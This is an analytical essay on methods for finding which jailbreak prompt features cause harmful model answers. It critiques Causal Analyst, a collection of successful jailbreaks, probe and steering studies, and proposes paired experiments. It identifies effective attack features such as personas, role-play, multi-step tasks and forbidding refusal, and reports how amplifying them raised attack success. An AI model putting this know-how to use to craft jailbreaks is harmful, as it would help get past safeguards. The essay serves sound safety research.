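Prompt-rewriting experiments test only the features that someone has chosen to edit. With a labelled collection of prompts, an analyst can compare dozens of features at once. Pan and colleagues did this with a system called Causal Analyst and name two features as primary causes of harmful answers: giving the model a positive persona and increasing the number of steps in the task. Their data support the weaker claim that these features tend to occur alongside harmful answers.

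### The design of Causal Analyst

The team used 100 templates, which are attack prompts with a gap for the harmful request. They wrote some and took the rest from public sources. Putting each of 50 requests into every template gave 5,000 prompts, which they sent to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. The models date from August 2023 to October 2024. Simple programs measured features such as length, and GPT-4o labelled those that need judgment, such as tone. A language model also sorted the responses into five overlapping types: harmful, warning, refusal, guidance and neutral. "Harmful" has a broader meaning here than in other studies, which look for specific harmful help. It includes content that is inappropriate by Chinese laws and values, such as an insulting reply about a celebrity.

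Testing every template with every request on every model ensures that templates with a persona don't succeed more often just because people used them for easier requests or on weaker models. But each template has its own combination of features, so one with a persona may also be longer or include commands or a fictional setting, and these could explain its success.

### From a table of features to a causal graph

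Estimating an effect produces a number, such as 5 points, for one chosen feature, while causal discovery looks for the arrows between the variables in a table. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls some discovery methods constraint-based. In these, an algorithm tests which variables become independent when others are held fixed, then looks for a graph that would produce this pattern. For example, if role-play and compliance are unrelated among prompts of the same length, the algorithm removes the direct arrow between them.

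This inference can fail when two influences cancel. Suppose role-play directly raises compliance by 10 points but also makes prompts longer, and the extra length lowers compliance by 10 points. Role-play and compliance are then uncorrelated, and the algorithm wrongly removes the arrow between them. Discovery methods exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection and not a coincidence.

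Several causal graphs can also fit the same data. For the thousand invented prompts from the first section, an algorithm given only these data and the fact that compliance comes last can't determine whether length affects role-play or role-play affects length. If longer prompts are more likely to include role-play because of their length, the effect of role-play is 5 points. If role-play makes prompts longer, its effect is 23 points, including the effect of the added length. *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects* (2023) therefore works with a set of possible average effects, which here would be 5 and 23. An unmeasured confounder, such as the writer's skill, would add further possibilities.

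Features that define one another cause a different problem, which *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) illustrates with three variables. To apply this to prompts, suppose that naming a character automatically puts a prompt in the category "role-play", and that role-play raises compliance. Once we know whether a prompt names a character, the category adds no information about compliance, so a standard algorithm removes the arrow from role-play to compliance. Once we know the category, whether the prompt names a character adds no information either, so the algorithm also removes the arrow from naming a character to compliance, which leaves compliance with no cause. Some of Causal Analyst's features overlap in a similar way. Its broad categories contain narrower ones, and lexical richness is the number of distinct words divided by the total, so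 it usually falls as a template gets longer.

Pan and colleagues use a constraint-based algorithm only for comparison. Causal Analyst trains a neural network to reproduce the data from a matrix $A$ of arrow strengths between 42 variables, the 37 features and five response types. To keep the arrows from forming loops, it requires

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(I+\alpha\,A\circ A)^{m}\big]=m,$$

where $m$ is 42, $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $A\circ A$ squares each entry. Powers of a matrix add up the paths through the graph, and the trace counts those that return to their starting point, so the left side exceeds $m$ whenever there is a loop. Nothing in this procedure separates a cause from a confounded association. An arrow survives if it helps to reproduce the data.

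The researchers also ruled out 1,136 of the 1,764 entries in the matrix before training. Some of their rules are uncontroversial, such as the rule that a response cannot influence the type of attack that produced it. Others are assumptions about how people write. Features from different attack families cannot be connected, so the graph has no arrow between a persona and a false factual claim, for instance, even if writers often combine the two. The graph also has no variable for the writer's choice, so it must account for any such correlation in some other way.

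The final graph has 213 arrows. It contains all 174 that the constraint-based algorithm found, and a third algorithm found all 213 along with 168 more. Pan and colleagues consider their graph a good balance between the other two. But the overlap is weak support for the graph, because all three algorithms used the same data.

The published lists of direct causes are also hard to interpret. The lists for harmful answers and warnings contain the same five causes: the type of encryption, a positive persona, a background task, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. A positive persona is also on the lists for refusals and guidance. It could raise harmful answers and lower refusals, but the lists don't show whether a cause raises or lowers an outcome. They also don't show the size of each effect in percentage points, so a developer can't tell from them how much safer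 a model would be if it resisted personas.

### One hundred templates

Lexical richness has the same value in all 350 rows that share a template, because the program computes it from the template without the request filled in. The data therefore contain only 100 independent values for any feature set by the template, and adding more requests or models does not increase that number.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such grouping by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

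$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(\bar n-1).$$

Here $\bar n$ is the number of rows per group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. The figures in the table are for a case in which half the templates have the feature and 20% of attempts succeed.

| Correlation within a template ($\rho$) | Equivalent independent attempts | Standard error of the difference |
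|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 0.4 points |
| 0.05 | 1,897 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 975 | 2.6 points |
| 0.3 | 331 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 points |

An analyst who ignored the grouping would be certain that a 3-point difference was real, because it would appear to be seven standard errors. With a correlation of only 0.1 within groups, the same difference is little more than one standard error. Large corrections also occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after he accounted for questions that shared a passage.

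The correction is unnecessary for someone who wants to know only how these 100 templates perform. A claim about positive personas in general needs it because the claim also covers templates that nobody has written yet. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as a random sample for this reason. When a researcher makes a general claim but treats the tested items as the full set, psychologists call the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a term that *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces to Clark (1973).

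*GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual correction needs about 50 groups. A hundred templates are enough by that standard, but if only eight of them have a given feature, one side of the comparison has eight groups. *Position* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals can fail on grouped questions when data are scarce. A regression with 37 features on 100 templates also has only 62 degrees of freedom left.

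Grouping also misleads causal discovery. Across 100 templates, two unrelated features typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, by chance. The constraint-based algorithm in the comparison used a correlation test at the 5% level that treated the 35,000 rows as independent. With that many independent rows, any correlation stronger than about 0.01 would be statistically significant, so the algorithm would initially connect about nine in ten pairs of unrelated template features.

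Pan and colleagues set aside 5,000 rows for validation and balanced them by type of response, not by template. If they drew the rows at random within each type, almost every validation prompt also appears word for word in the training data, paired with another model's response. The classifier's good score (0.81, where 1 is perfect) is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar template.

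### What the validation tests rule out

To check that the graph reflected real dependencies, the researchers shuffled the data so that prompt features no longer matched the responses. The classifier's score fell to 0.66, and the number of arrows dropped from 213 to 78.

The test shows that the original data contain associations between features and responses, but shuffling removes confounded associations as well as causal ones. In the thousand invented prompts, it would remove the entire 23-point gap for role-play, including the 18 points that come from length. The two graphs differ by 135 arrows, which is also the difference in their sizes, so all 78 arrows in the shuffled graph also appear in the original. These arrows may connect features with each other, since the shuffle left those relationships intact. If so, the test doesn't check them.

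In a second test, which was closer to an experiment, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite prompts to amplify the features the graph had identified, then measured attack success again. As controls, they lengthened the prompts with either the model's own padding tokens or a marker telling it to ignore them.

| Prompts | Length in tokens | Qwen | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 137 | 23.66% | 14.34% |
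| With padding tokens | 144 | 23.81% | 13.98% |
| With ignore markers | 144 | 24.68% | 13.87% |
| With chosen features amplified | 146 | 28.01% | 15.07% |

Success on two other models rose by about 3 points. The tables give no confidence intervals, so we can't easily tell which of these changes exceed chance. If the validation rows are split evenly across the models, each model has about 700, and the difference between two independent rates would have a standard error of about 2.3 points for Qwen and 1.9 for LLaMA-3. The 4.4-point rise on Qwen would then be suggestive, but the 0.7-point rise on LLaMA-3 could easily be due to chance. Comparing each prompt with its own rewrite could give more precise estimates.

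The padding controls make it unlikely that about seven extra tokens explain the rise on Qwen. They don't test the effect of length in real prompts, where extra words set a scene, add background or give more instructions, because padding has none of that content.

More importantly, no arm of the experiment amplified features that were merely correlated with success. The graph would have had good support if strengthening equally correlated features that it did not identify as causes had left the success rate unchanged. Without this arm, the rise could come from making prompts more like successful attacks in general. The rewriting model is likely to do that, because it learned by turning weakened templates back into the originals. In its intended use, the system also keeps rewriting until the classifier predicts success, which could work even if the classifier had learned only associations.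 The experiment also lacked a plain paraphrase for comparison, which the experiments on rewriting suggest is needed.

The edits may not isolate the intended feature either. In the published example, an edit meant to add task steps introduced an instruction about the form of the reply, which may itself affect compliance.

Results look more dramatic on two public benchmarks, where success on Baichuan2 rose from 11.00% to 26.77% (TwinBreak) and from zero to 12.82% (StrongREJECT). But these benchmarks start from harmful requests rather than finished attacks, so the rise shows that adding attack features helps, which was already clear. The initial success rates are also low. Qwen's 6.67% on StrongREJECT matches four successes out of 60.

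Pan and colleagues also built a defence that extracts the underlying request from a prompt, which cut the success rate of amplified attacks to 5% on their own data. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show which part of the template made the model comply, because removing the whole template would help in any case. The graph is probably best used as a list of candidate features to test by controlled rewriting.

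### Collections that keep what worked

Many of the 100 templates came from public sources, and people tend to share prompts that worked. A collection without failures cannot yield success rates, and comparing its prompts with ordinary prompts doesn't solve this. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, lists "character" and "ethical" among the most common keywords in jailbreak prompts. These words help a filter recognise attempts, but they may be just as common in attempts that failed.

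Selecting only successful prompts also changes the correlations between features. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts, half with role-play and half with an imperative tone, and the two features occur independently. Each feature adds 30 percentage points to a base success rate of 10%, and the collection keeps only the successes.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 10% | 25 |
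| Role-play only | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Tone only | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Both | 250 | 70% | 175 |

Among the 400 kept prompts, 80% of those without an imperative tone use role-play, compared with 64% of those with it. The features look like substitutes because a prompt that lacked one usually needed the other to succeed. This association depends on how the effects combine, and it would disappear if each feature multiplied the success rate by a fixed factor.

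The distortion carries over when a researcher tests the kept prompts on a new model. Suppose role-play has no effect on this model, which complies with 50% of prompts that have an imperative tone and 20% of those that don't. Of the role-play prompts, 64% have the tone, against 80% of the rest, so the role-play prompts succeed 39% of the time and the others 44%. Role-play therefore appears to lower compliance by 5 points. Adjusting for tone would correct this, but a researcher can't do the same for features that nobody has labelled.

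Recording failures avoids this bias but not confounding. Giarrusso and colleagues kept the failed dialogues in their collection and found that one task, getting round an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48% and skewed the comparison between techniques. After they excluded that task, a well-known composite persona attack became the most effective combination, with a success rate of 31.8%.

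### How much prompts differ

An experiment with human attackers shows how much of a prompt's success its labels leave unexplained. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 726 prompts, half of them text-only and half with an image, and sent each to four models. Seventeen annotators supplied 47,408 harm ratings. The analysis used a mixed model, a regression that gives each prompt and each annotator an adjustment of its own:

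$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{measured properties}+u_{\text{prompt}}+v_{\text{annotator}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a harmful rating. The measured properties are the target model, the attack strategy, the kind of harm, the presence of an image, and how the prompt uses it. The adjustment $u$ accounts for everything else about the prompt, including who wrote it, and $v$ accounts for how readily the annotator rates responses as harmful.

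The variance was 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators. If a typical prompt has a 20% chance of success, a prompt with the same measured properties but one standard deviation more effective would have a 63% chance, and one that is one standard deviation less effective would have a 4% chance. The same comparison between annotators gives a range of only 11% to 33%. Most of the unexplained variation is therefore between prompts, which is a reason to expect substantial correlation within templates too.

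Role-play was associated with 4.2 times the odds of success compared with prompts that added noise or distractions. In log-odds, the estimate is 1.43 with a standard error of 0.41, while comparisons between target models have standard errors of about 0.07. The target models are easier to compare because they all received the same prompts, whereas strategies varied only between prompts. Each text-only prompt had a counterpart with an image, so the 254 role-play prompts represent 127 ideas and the 66 with added noise represent 33. The variation between ideas alone gives

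$$\sqrt{\frac{3.67}{127}+\frac{3.67}{33}}\approx0.37,$$

which is most of the reported 0.41. More annotators or more target models would hardly have narrowed the estimate. More prompts would have.

Van Doren and Ford also list forbidding the model to refuse and claiming a good purpose among the effective strategies, but in their results neither differs significantly from added noise. Even the role-play result is only an association, because the writers chose their own strategies and may have used role-play for requests that were easier to disguise. The mixed model gives a more accurate standard error, but it assumes that unmeasured differences between prompts are unrelated to strategy. An analysis of Causal Analyst's data that adjusted for each template would have the same limitation.

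### Features of the prompt and states of the model

Other researchers look for causes inside the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of causal research on jailbreaks, distinguishes interventions on tokens from those on neurons, layers and internal representations. Changing an internal state can show that the state influences the response, but not which words in the prompt produced that state.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On data balanced so that half the attempts succeeded, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of five open-weight models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. When the researchers tested probes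 on an attack method left out of training, accuracy averaged under 70% for most models and was often worse than guessing.

They conclude that different methods exploit different features. The probes may also have learned to recognise the methods. If half the data came from a method that succeeds 90% of the time and half from one that succeeds 10% of the time, a probe that detected only the method would be 90% accurate without having learned why some attempts with the same method succeed and others fail. This problem resembles the one with templates, and testing the probes on methods left out of training is the right way to expose it.

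Kirch and colleagues then shifted the model's internal states until a probe would predict success or failure. These shifts raised or lowered compliance with 100 plain harmful requests, and nonlinear probes gave more reliable control. This is causal evidence about the internal states, but not about role-play or imperative tone, because the requests contained neither and the experiment did not add them.

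In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. For each type, they averaged the difference in the model's internal state between requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this average from the internal state while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. The success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every type, and usually below 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate at 57% to 71%, so part of the fall comes from disrupting the internal state at all, rather than from removing what the jailbreak added.

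The two results are compatible. Subtracting the average difference moves the state back towards that of a plain harmful request, which models usually refuse. This could restore refusal even if each jailbreak had succeeded for a different reason. Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack is harder, because the probe needs to detect what makes an attack succeed. Ball and colleagues included only jailbreak types that worked well, so their results don't show how successful and unsuccessful types differ.

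Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, try to explain individual successes. Their method, LOCA, starts with a jailbreak that worked and the plain version of the same request, which the model refused. It proceeds as follows:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request.
2. At one token, replace the strength of one concept in the jailbreak's internal state with its strength in the plain version. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder.
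3. Choose the replacement expected to bring the model's first output token closest to the refusal.
4. Repeat, taking earlier replacements into account.

On a Llama model, six to eight replacements in an early layer were enough on average, while earlier methods often still failed after 20. An output counted as a refusal if its first token matched the first token of the original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that this shortcut is imperfect.

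In one example, two replacements restored refusal. One strengthened a concept that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept that responds to harmless questions about code. One replacement was at a marker the chat software adds after the user's text and the other was at a punctuation mark, rather than at words describing the request. This is typical in the middle layers, where these tokens already contain information from earlier words. Deleting the punctuation mark from the prompt would not necessarily have the same effect.

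The concepts can be hard to interpret. In an earlier layer, the last replacement needed to restore refusal strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect they had misread that concept. They also analysed only pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded. Jailbreaks that failed might show the same internal differences, which would then not explain why the successful ones worked.

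To link such a mechanism to role-play, a researcher would also have to change the words of the prompt. They would add role-play to a fixed request, check that the relevant concepts change, and then reverse only those changes to see how much of the added compliance disappears.

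## Which assumptions hold when the reader is a language model

Most estimators for text treatments come from studies of human readers. People bring knowledge and moods that the analyst can't see, and their first reading of a text affects later ones. Language models avoid both problems, so some of the estimators' assumptions are easier to meet. Others are harder, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and attackers and developers keep adapting to each other.

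### The text as the only input

A model in a fresh conversation has only its input, whereas an employee who answers a complaint may know things about the customer that the complaint doesn't mention. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as a random draw from $f_\theta(y\mid x,p)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the task and $p$ is the wording around it, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If the parameters, system prompt and sampling settings are fixed, the text contains every confounder.

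Having a language model as the reader secures ignorability given the true confounders, but it doesn't remove the confounder trap. Neubrander and colleagues list the requirements on the representation as separate assumptions, and having a model as the reader doesn't help an embedding meet them.

Even ignorability depends on the settings being fixed. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of conversations to estimate whether users leave after a refusal. In WildChat, at least 99.6% of conversations with each model ran at the default sampling settings. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users could adjust the randomness of the responses, and the dataset does not record their choices. If people who write elaborate role-play also tend to raise the randomness, the setting is a confounder that no analysis of the text can remove.

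A related problem arises when researchers count a prompt blocked by a filter outside the model as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* did this with one prompt, which a provider's input classifier blocked before the model could answer. One case hardly matters, but a filter that blocks role-play would make role-play lower the measured compliance rate even if it had no effect on the model. The analyst therefore has to choose between estimating the effect on the model alone, which a developer needs when retraining it, and the effect on the whole service, which someone forecasting misuse needs.

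### Second attempts

Submitting each prompt in a new conversation keeps one prompt from affecting the response to another, but usage logs lack this separation because people read a refusal and try again. Kireyev found one model whose users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, and attributed this to persistent users repeating the request, but the estimate's interval was wide and included zero.

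Retrying can bias the estimated effect of a feature even when each attempt starts a new conversation. Suppose 1,000 people each make a plain request, half on topics where the model complies 80% of the time and half on topics where it complies 10% of the time. The 550 who are refused then retry with role-play, which raises compliance by 10 points on every topic. These second attempts succeed 180 times (33%), compared with 45% for the plain requests. Role-play appears to lower compliance by 12 points because people used it mainly on requests that the model tends to refuse. Adjusting for topic recovers the 10 points in this example, but only because all requests on a topic are equally likely to succeed.

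### Both versions of a prompt

A researcher can submit a prompt to a model both with and without a feature, but must first write the missing version. This is easy when the feature is a sentence that can be added or removed without changing the rest. An and colleagues tested four manipulative styles, such as demanding obedience and threatening to stop using the model, by placing a passage in each style before an unchanged exam question. Using every combination of the passages with each of two system prompts gave 32 versions of every question. The features of real jailbreak prompts are seldom this easy to separate from the rest of the text.

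In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tried to divide 296 harmful requests into a topic, an operation (what the writer wants done) and a modifier asking for detail. Only 147 requests had three separable parts, and an independent audit accepted the division in 86 of those, or 29% of the original set. These were plain requests, not elaborate attacks. An experiment restricted to prompts that separate cleanly may therefore provide little evidence about the others.

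### Wording and interactions

A researcher can specify exactly which words of a prompt to change, but not how the change will affect the model's interpretation of the prompt. In their work on counterfactual prompting, Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with this. A researcher can narrow the edit until its possible versions are interchangeable, try many wordings and check that the effect is stable, or justify averaging over the wordings. Trying many wordings is the most practical choice with a model because each extra test takes few resources.

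Details that seem irrelevant can matter more than the feature under study. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that put harmful content in images. They credited a property with an effect only if it was the only measured property that changed. Their own earlier comparisons failed this rule because images with more tiles also differed in how visible the harmful text was. When they held visibility fixed, the number of regions had no detectable effect. They could credit only one result, a 12-point effect on one model, to a single measured property. On another model, two versions of an image that differed in padding and borders had success rates 19 points apart, though that figure comes from one response per prompt. The rule did not cover padding, and a similar rule for prompts would protect only against differences that someone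 had thought to measure.

Effects also depend on the model and on the rest of the prompt. Nawal and colleagues measured whether a model called a web-retrieval tool, not whether it wrote harmful text. The effect of the requested operation averaged 19 points across seven models but ranged from −6 to +40. An and colleagues found that some manipulative styles had opposite effects on different models. Fixing the model and system prompt makes the effect well defined, but the estimate then applies only to that combination.

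### Attackers and updates

People who write jailbreak prompts adapt to what works. If a developer trains a model to resist one kind of role-play, attackers may combine role-play with something else or abandon it. The mix of role-play versions then changes, which changes the average effect of role-play. Human readers change too, but they rarely face writers who search this systematically for their weaknesses.

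Developers can also change a model without changing its public name. To guard against this, Kireyev selected WildChat conversations by exact model version, which was the same in at least 99.7% of each set. In an experiment, a researcher can request a specific version and test both forms of each prompt at about the same time. This makes the comparison fair, but the result may be out of date after the next release.

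### When observational adjustment is worth the trouble

No published study appears to have applied the text-treatment estimators to jailbreak compliance. The study by Pan and colleagues is the closest in subject, but it used causal discovery instead. Meguimtsop and Acuna's misconduct study adjusted for only a few labelled properties.

Other work uses similar methods for different questions. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) applies regression on residuals to compressed embeddings of prompts, with task performance as the outcome. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses propensity weights to compare edits made by automatic prompt-improvement systems. It reports the results as adjusted associations, not causal effects, partly because a single edit often changes several features.

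The gap may exist partly because there is little need to fill it. A researcher with access to the target model can rewrite prompts and observe the responses, rather than infer the features' effects from a confounded collection of prompts. Kireyev gives good reasons why a company may be unable to experiment on refusals. It would have to deliberately help real users with risky requests, and a business that rents a model from another company cannot change when the model refuses. These objections hardly apply to prompt features, which a researcher can test without involving users.

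Kireyev's method does not carry over to prompt features either. It relies on a model sometimes refusing and sometimes answering nearly identical prompts, which makes it partly random who receives a refusal. Randomness in the model's sampling has no effect on whether a prompt contains role-play. Adjusting for an embedding of the prompt is also much safer when the treatment is the model's response, because the response isn't part of the prompt.

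The case for adjustment is strongest when nobody can query the model any more. Kireyev estimated that refusals by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lowered the chance that a user continued by 17 percentage points, and only old logs could provide that estimate. Someone who wants to know why attacks on that version succeeded must also rely on old logs.

Researchers have less need for the responses in a current model's usage logs, because they can resubmit the logged prompts with and without the feature. They need the logged responses only if those responses depended on something they can't reproduce, such as an earlier conversation or an unrecorded system prompt.

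An experiment on a random sample of real jailbreak prompts estimates a feature's effect in the population of real attacks, provided the rewriting model can edit every prompt in the sample. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, only 58% of the planned edits were usable. An analyst could use observational methods to estimate the effect for the remaining 42%, after checking that they agree with the experiment on the 58%. The two groups may still differ, since the missing prompts include those that the rewriting model refused to edit.

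When a rewriter can't isolate a feature, observational methods help only if the feature varies naturally among similar prompts. The irregular style of a hurried human writer might be one example, if a language model can't reproduce it. But if a rewriter can't remove role-play because the prompt contains nothing else, the collection probably has no comparable prompts without role-play either, and adjustment fails for lack of overlap.

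### A design for one feature

Imperative tone is a good feature for a first experiment because a writer can usually ask for the same thing with an order or a neutral request. For prompt $i$, let $p_i(1)$ be the probability that the model complies with the version that gives orders and $p_i(0)$ the probability for the neutral version. The effect is

$$\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[p_i(1)-p_i(0)\big].$$

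The definition is incomplete until the researcher names the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, judging rule and prompt collection. Taking one prompt from each group of near-copies keeps a popular template from dominating the average.

A language model writes both versions of each prompt, so both have been rewritten once. The passage containing the harmful request stays identical, and reviewers who can't see the responses check that nothing else has changed. Using several wordings of the orders reduces the risk of measuring the effect of one phrase. If 58% of the edits are usable, as in the misconduct study, the researcher needs about 810 prompts to get 470 pairs.

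Removing randomness from sampling would make responses more repeatable, but Miller advises against it. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between one third and one across the questions, so its average score is 67%. Without randomness, it always gives the answer it finds more likely and scores 75%. Removing randomness could also change a compliance rate, so the experiment should use the settings that real users face.

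**The number of pairs.** Miller's formula for the required number of questions, applied here to pairs of prompts, is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_1^2/K+\sigma_0^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect to detect, $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect between prompts, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the average random variation between responses to the same version, and $K$ is the number of responses per version. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold, the two $z$ values sum to 2.80.

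Suppose the model complies with 35% of requests phrased as orders and 30% of the same requests phrased neutrally, with one response sampled for each version. Suppose also that it complies only with the order in 10% of pairs and only with the neutral request in 5%, so the outcomes differ in 15% of pairs. The variance of the difference is then $0.15-0.05^2=0.1475$, and the experiment needs 463 pairs, or about 470 with a small margin. If the two groups consisted of unrelated prompts, the variance would be $0.35\times0.65+0.30\times0.70=0.4375$, and the experiment would need about 1,370 prompts in each group.

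The saving from pairing depends on how closely the responses to the two versions are related. If they were independent, 44% of pairs would be discordant and pairing would save nothing. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes a paired test of whether refusal depends on who benefits from a request, with four responses per version. Refusal rates differed in 32 of 88 pairs, 15 in one direction and 17 in the other. The average difference was −1.7 points (interval −10.7 to +6.8). The interval's width implies a variance of about 0.175 per pair, so a study with similar data would need about 550 pairs even with four responses per version. A small pilot is therefore worth running before fixing the sample size.

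Sampling more responses per version helps if much of the variation is random. Suppose $\omega^2$ accounts for 0.05 of the 0.1475 and the rest is random. Ten responses per version would then cut the number of pairs required from 463 to 188, but raise the number of responses from 926 to 3,760. This is worthwhile when usable pairs are scarce and queries are cheap.

Several prompts may contain the same harmful request, and their effects are likely to be similar. With five pairs per request and a correlation of 0.2 between their differences, the design effect is $1+0.2\times4=1.8$, so the required number of pairs rises from 470 to about 850. The researcher should resample whole requests, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions that have several paraphrases. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report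 standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If standard errors are half the correct size, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. Here, the researcher could submit the neutral version at the start and end of the experiment, then analyse the two sets of responses as if they came from different versions. A clear difference would suggest a change in the service or an error in the analysis.

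Auditing the judge that labels responses as compliant or not may take more work than running the model. Chen and colleagues report a disagreement of roughly 10 points between their judges, twice the effect this experiment aims to detect. With compliance near 30%, a false-positive rate that differs by 3 points between the two versions of a prompt creates a spurious effect of about 2 points. Measuring that difference to within 3 points would take nearly 800 hand-labelled non-compliant responses for each version, if the rates are around 10%. Hand-labelling one response to each version of all 470 prompts takes only 940 labels in total and avoids the spurious effect. A machine judge can then label any additional responses, and the hand labels can be used to correct its errors.

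### Scoring the adjustment methods

Researchers can also use the experiment to test observational methods. They build a confounded dataset from the experimental data, run each method on it, and check whether the method recovers the experimental result.

Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, show how to do this without changing the true effect. The researcher chooses a property $C$ that affects the outcome and decides how common the treatment should be at each value of it, written $P^*(T\mid C)$. The procedure keeps each unit with probability

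$$\frac{P^*(T\mid C)}{M\,P(T)},$$

where $P(T)$ is the treatment's frequency in the experiment and $M$ is the smallest number that keeps every probability at or below 1.

For example, a coin flip could decide whether each of 1,000 prompts is worded as an order or neutrally. Half the prompts are on easy topics, where the model often complies, and half are on hard ones. To make orders appear in 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, the new procedure keeps all the orders on easy topics, all the neutral requests on hard topics and a quarter of the rest. About 625 prompts remain, half of them still on easy topics. An older procedure could change this balance, and with it the true average effect. In one simulation where 30% of units received the treatment, the average error was 0.222 with the older procedure and 0.009 with the new one.

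A paired experiment can keep every prompt. For each prompt, the researcher draws one of the two versions with the chosen probability and hides the other. Repeating the draw gives many confounded collections, all with the same known answer.

Keith and colleagues tried their procedure on an experiment at a website for scholarly papers, where changing the order of two buttons affected clicks. The hidden confounder was the paper's field, and the methods received only the words of its title and abstract. The table gives the average error as a share of the true effect.

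| Method | Linear models | Tree-based models |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 21% | 21% |
| Adjustment for the true field | 12% | 12% |
| Outcome regression | 146% | 24% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 47% | 14% |
| Regression on residuals | 191% | 13% |

The linear methods did much worse than no adjustment, even though the treatment was not part of the text. The 12% error that remained after adjusting for the true field is sampling noise. The confounding was not much larger than this noise, so the test could not clearly distinguish between the better methods. Keith and colleagues recommend checking in advance that the confounding exceeds the noise.

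Suppose orders raise compliance by 5 points, and the model complies 30 points more often on easy topics. If 80% of the prompts with orders and 20% of those without are on easy topics, comparing the two groups' compliance rates overstates the effect of orders by (0.8 − 0.2) × 30 = 18 points. The researcher should also run a version with the shares reversed and one with no confounding, because some faulty methods would otherwise look accurate by luck.

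| Estimated effect of orders | Orders mostly on easy topics | No link with topic | Orders mostly on hard topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 23 points | 5 points | −13 points |
| A method that shrinks effects to a fifth | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| A method that works | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

By the algebra, linear regression on residualised embeddings should match the row for no adjustment. Raw embeddings could match either of the top two rows, depending on the estimator. Masking has a fair chance of working if a list of words captures most orders. Representations trained to predict the outcome may also work, but they need more data than the 470 pairs that are enough to estimate the effect itself.

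A test with 5,000 pairs would be affordable, since Kireyev puts the cost of machine labels at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The judge's errors matter less here than in the main experiment because the methods and the reference answer use the same labels. With 5,000 prompts, an estimate adjusted for the true topic would vary by roughly 1.5 points between confounded collections, and averaging over 20 collections would reduce this to about 0.3.

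A reasonable standard for success, set before the test, would have three parts. The average estimate should be within 2 points of the experimental answer in all three columns, which means removing about nine tenths of the 18-point bias. The method's 95% intervals should contain the experimental answer in at least 90% of collections. The method should also beat a simple regression on a short list of measured properties when the hidden confounder isn't on that list, since otherwise the learned representation adds nothing.

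Such a test would be more demanding than most published ones because it would use a model's real responses instead of simulated ones. Failing it would be a strong reason not to use a method on real logs, but passing it would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, because the researcher chose the confounder and guaranteed that orders and neutral requests both occur on every topic. In the logs of a retired model, copied templates may leave even a method that passed the test without comparable prompts.
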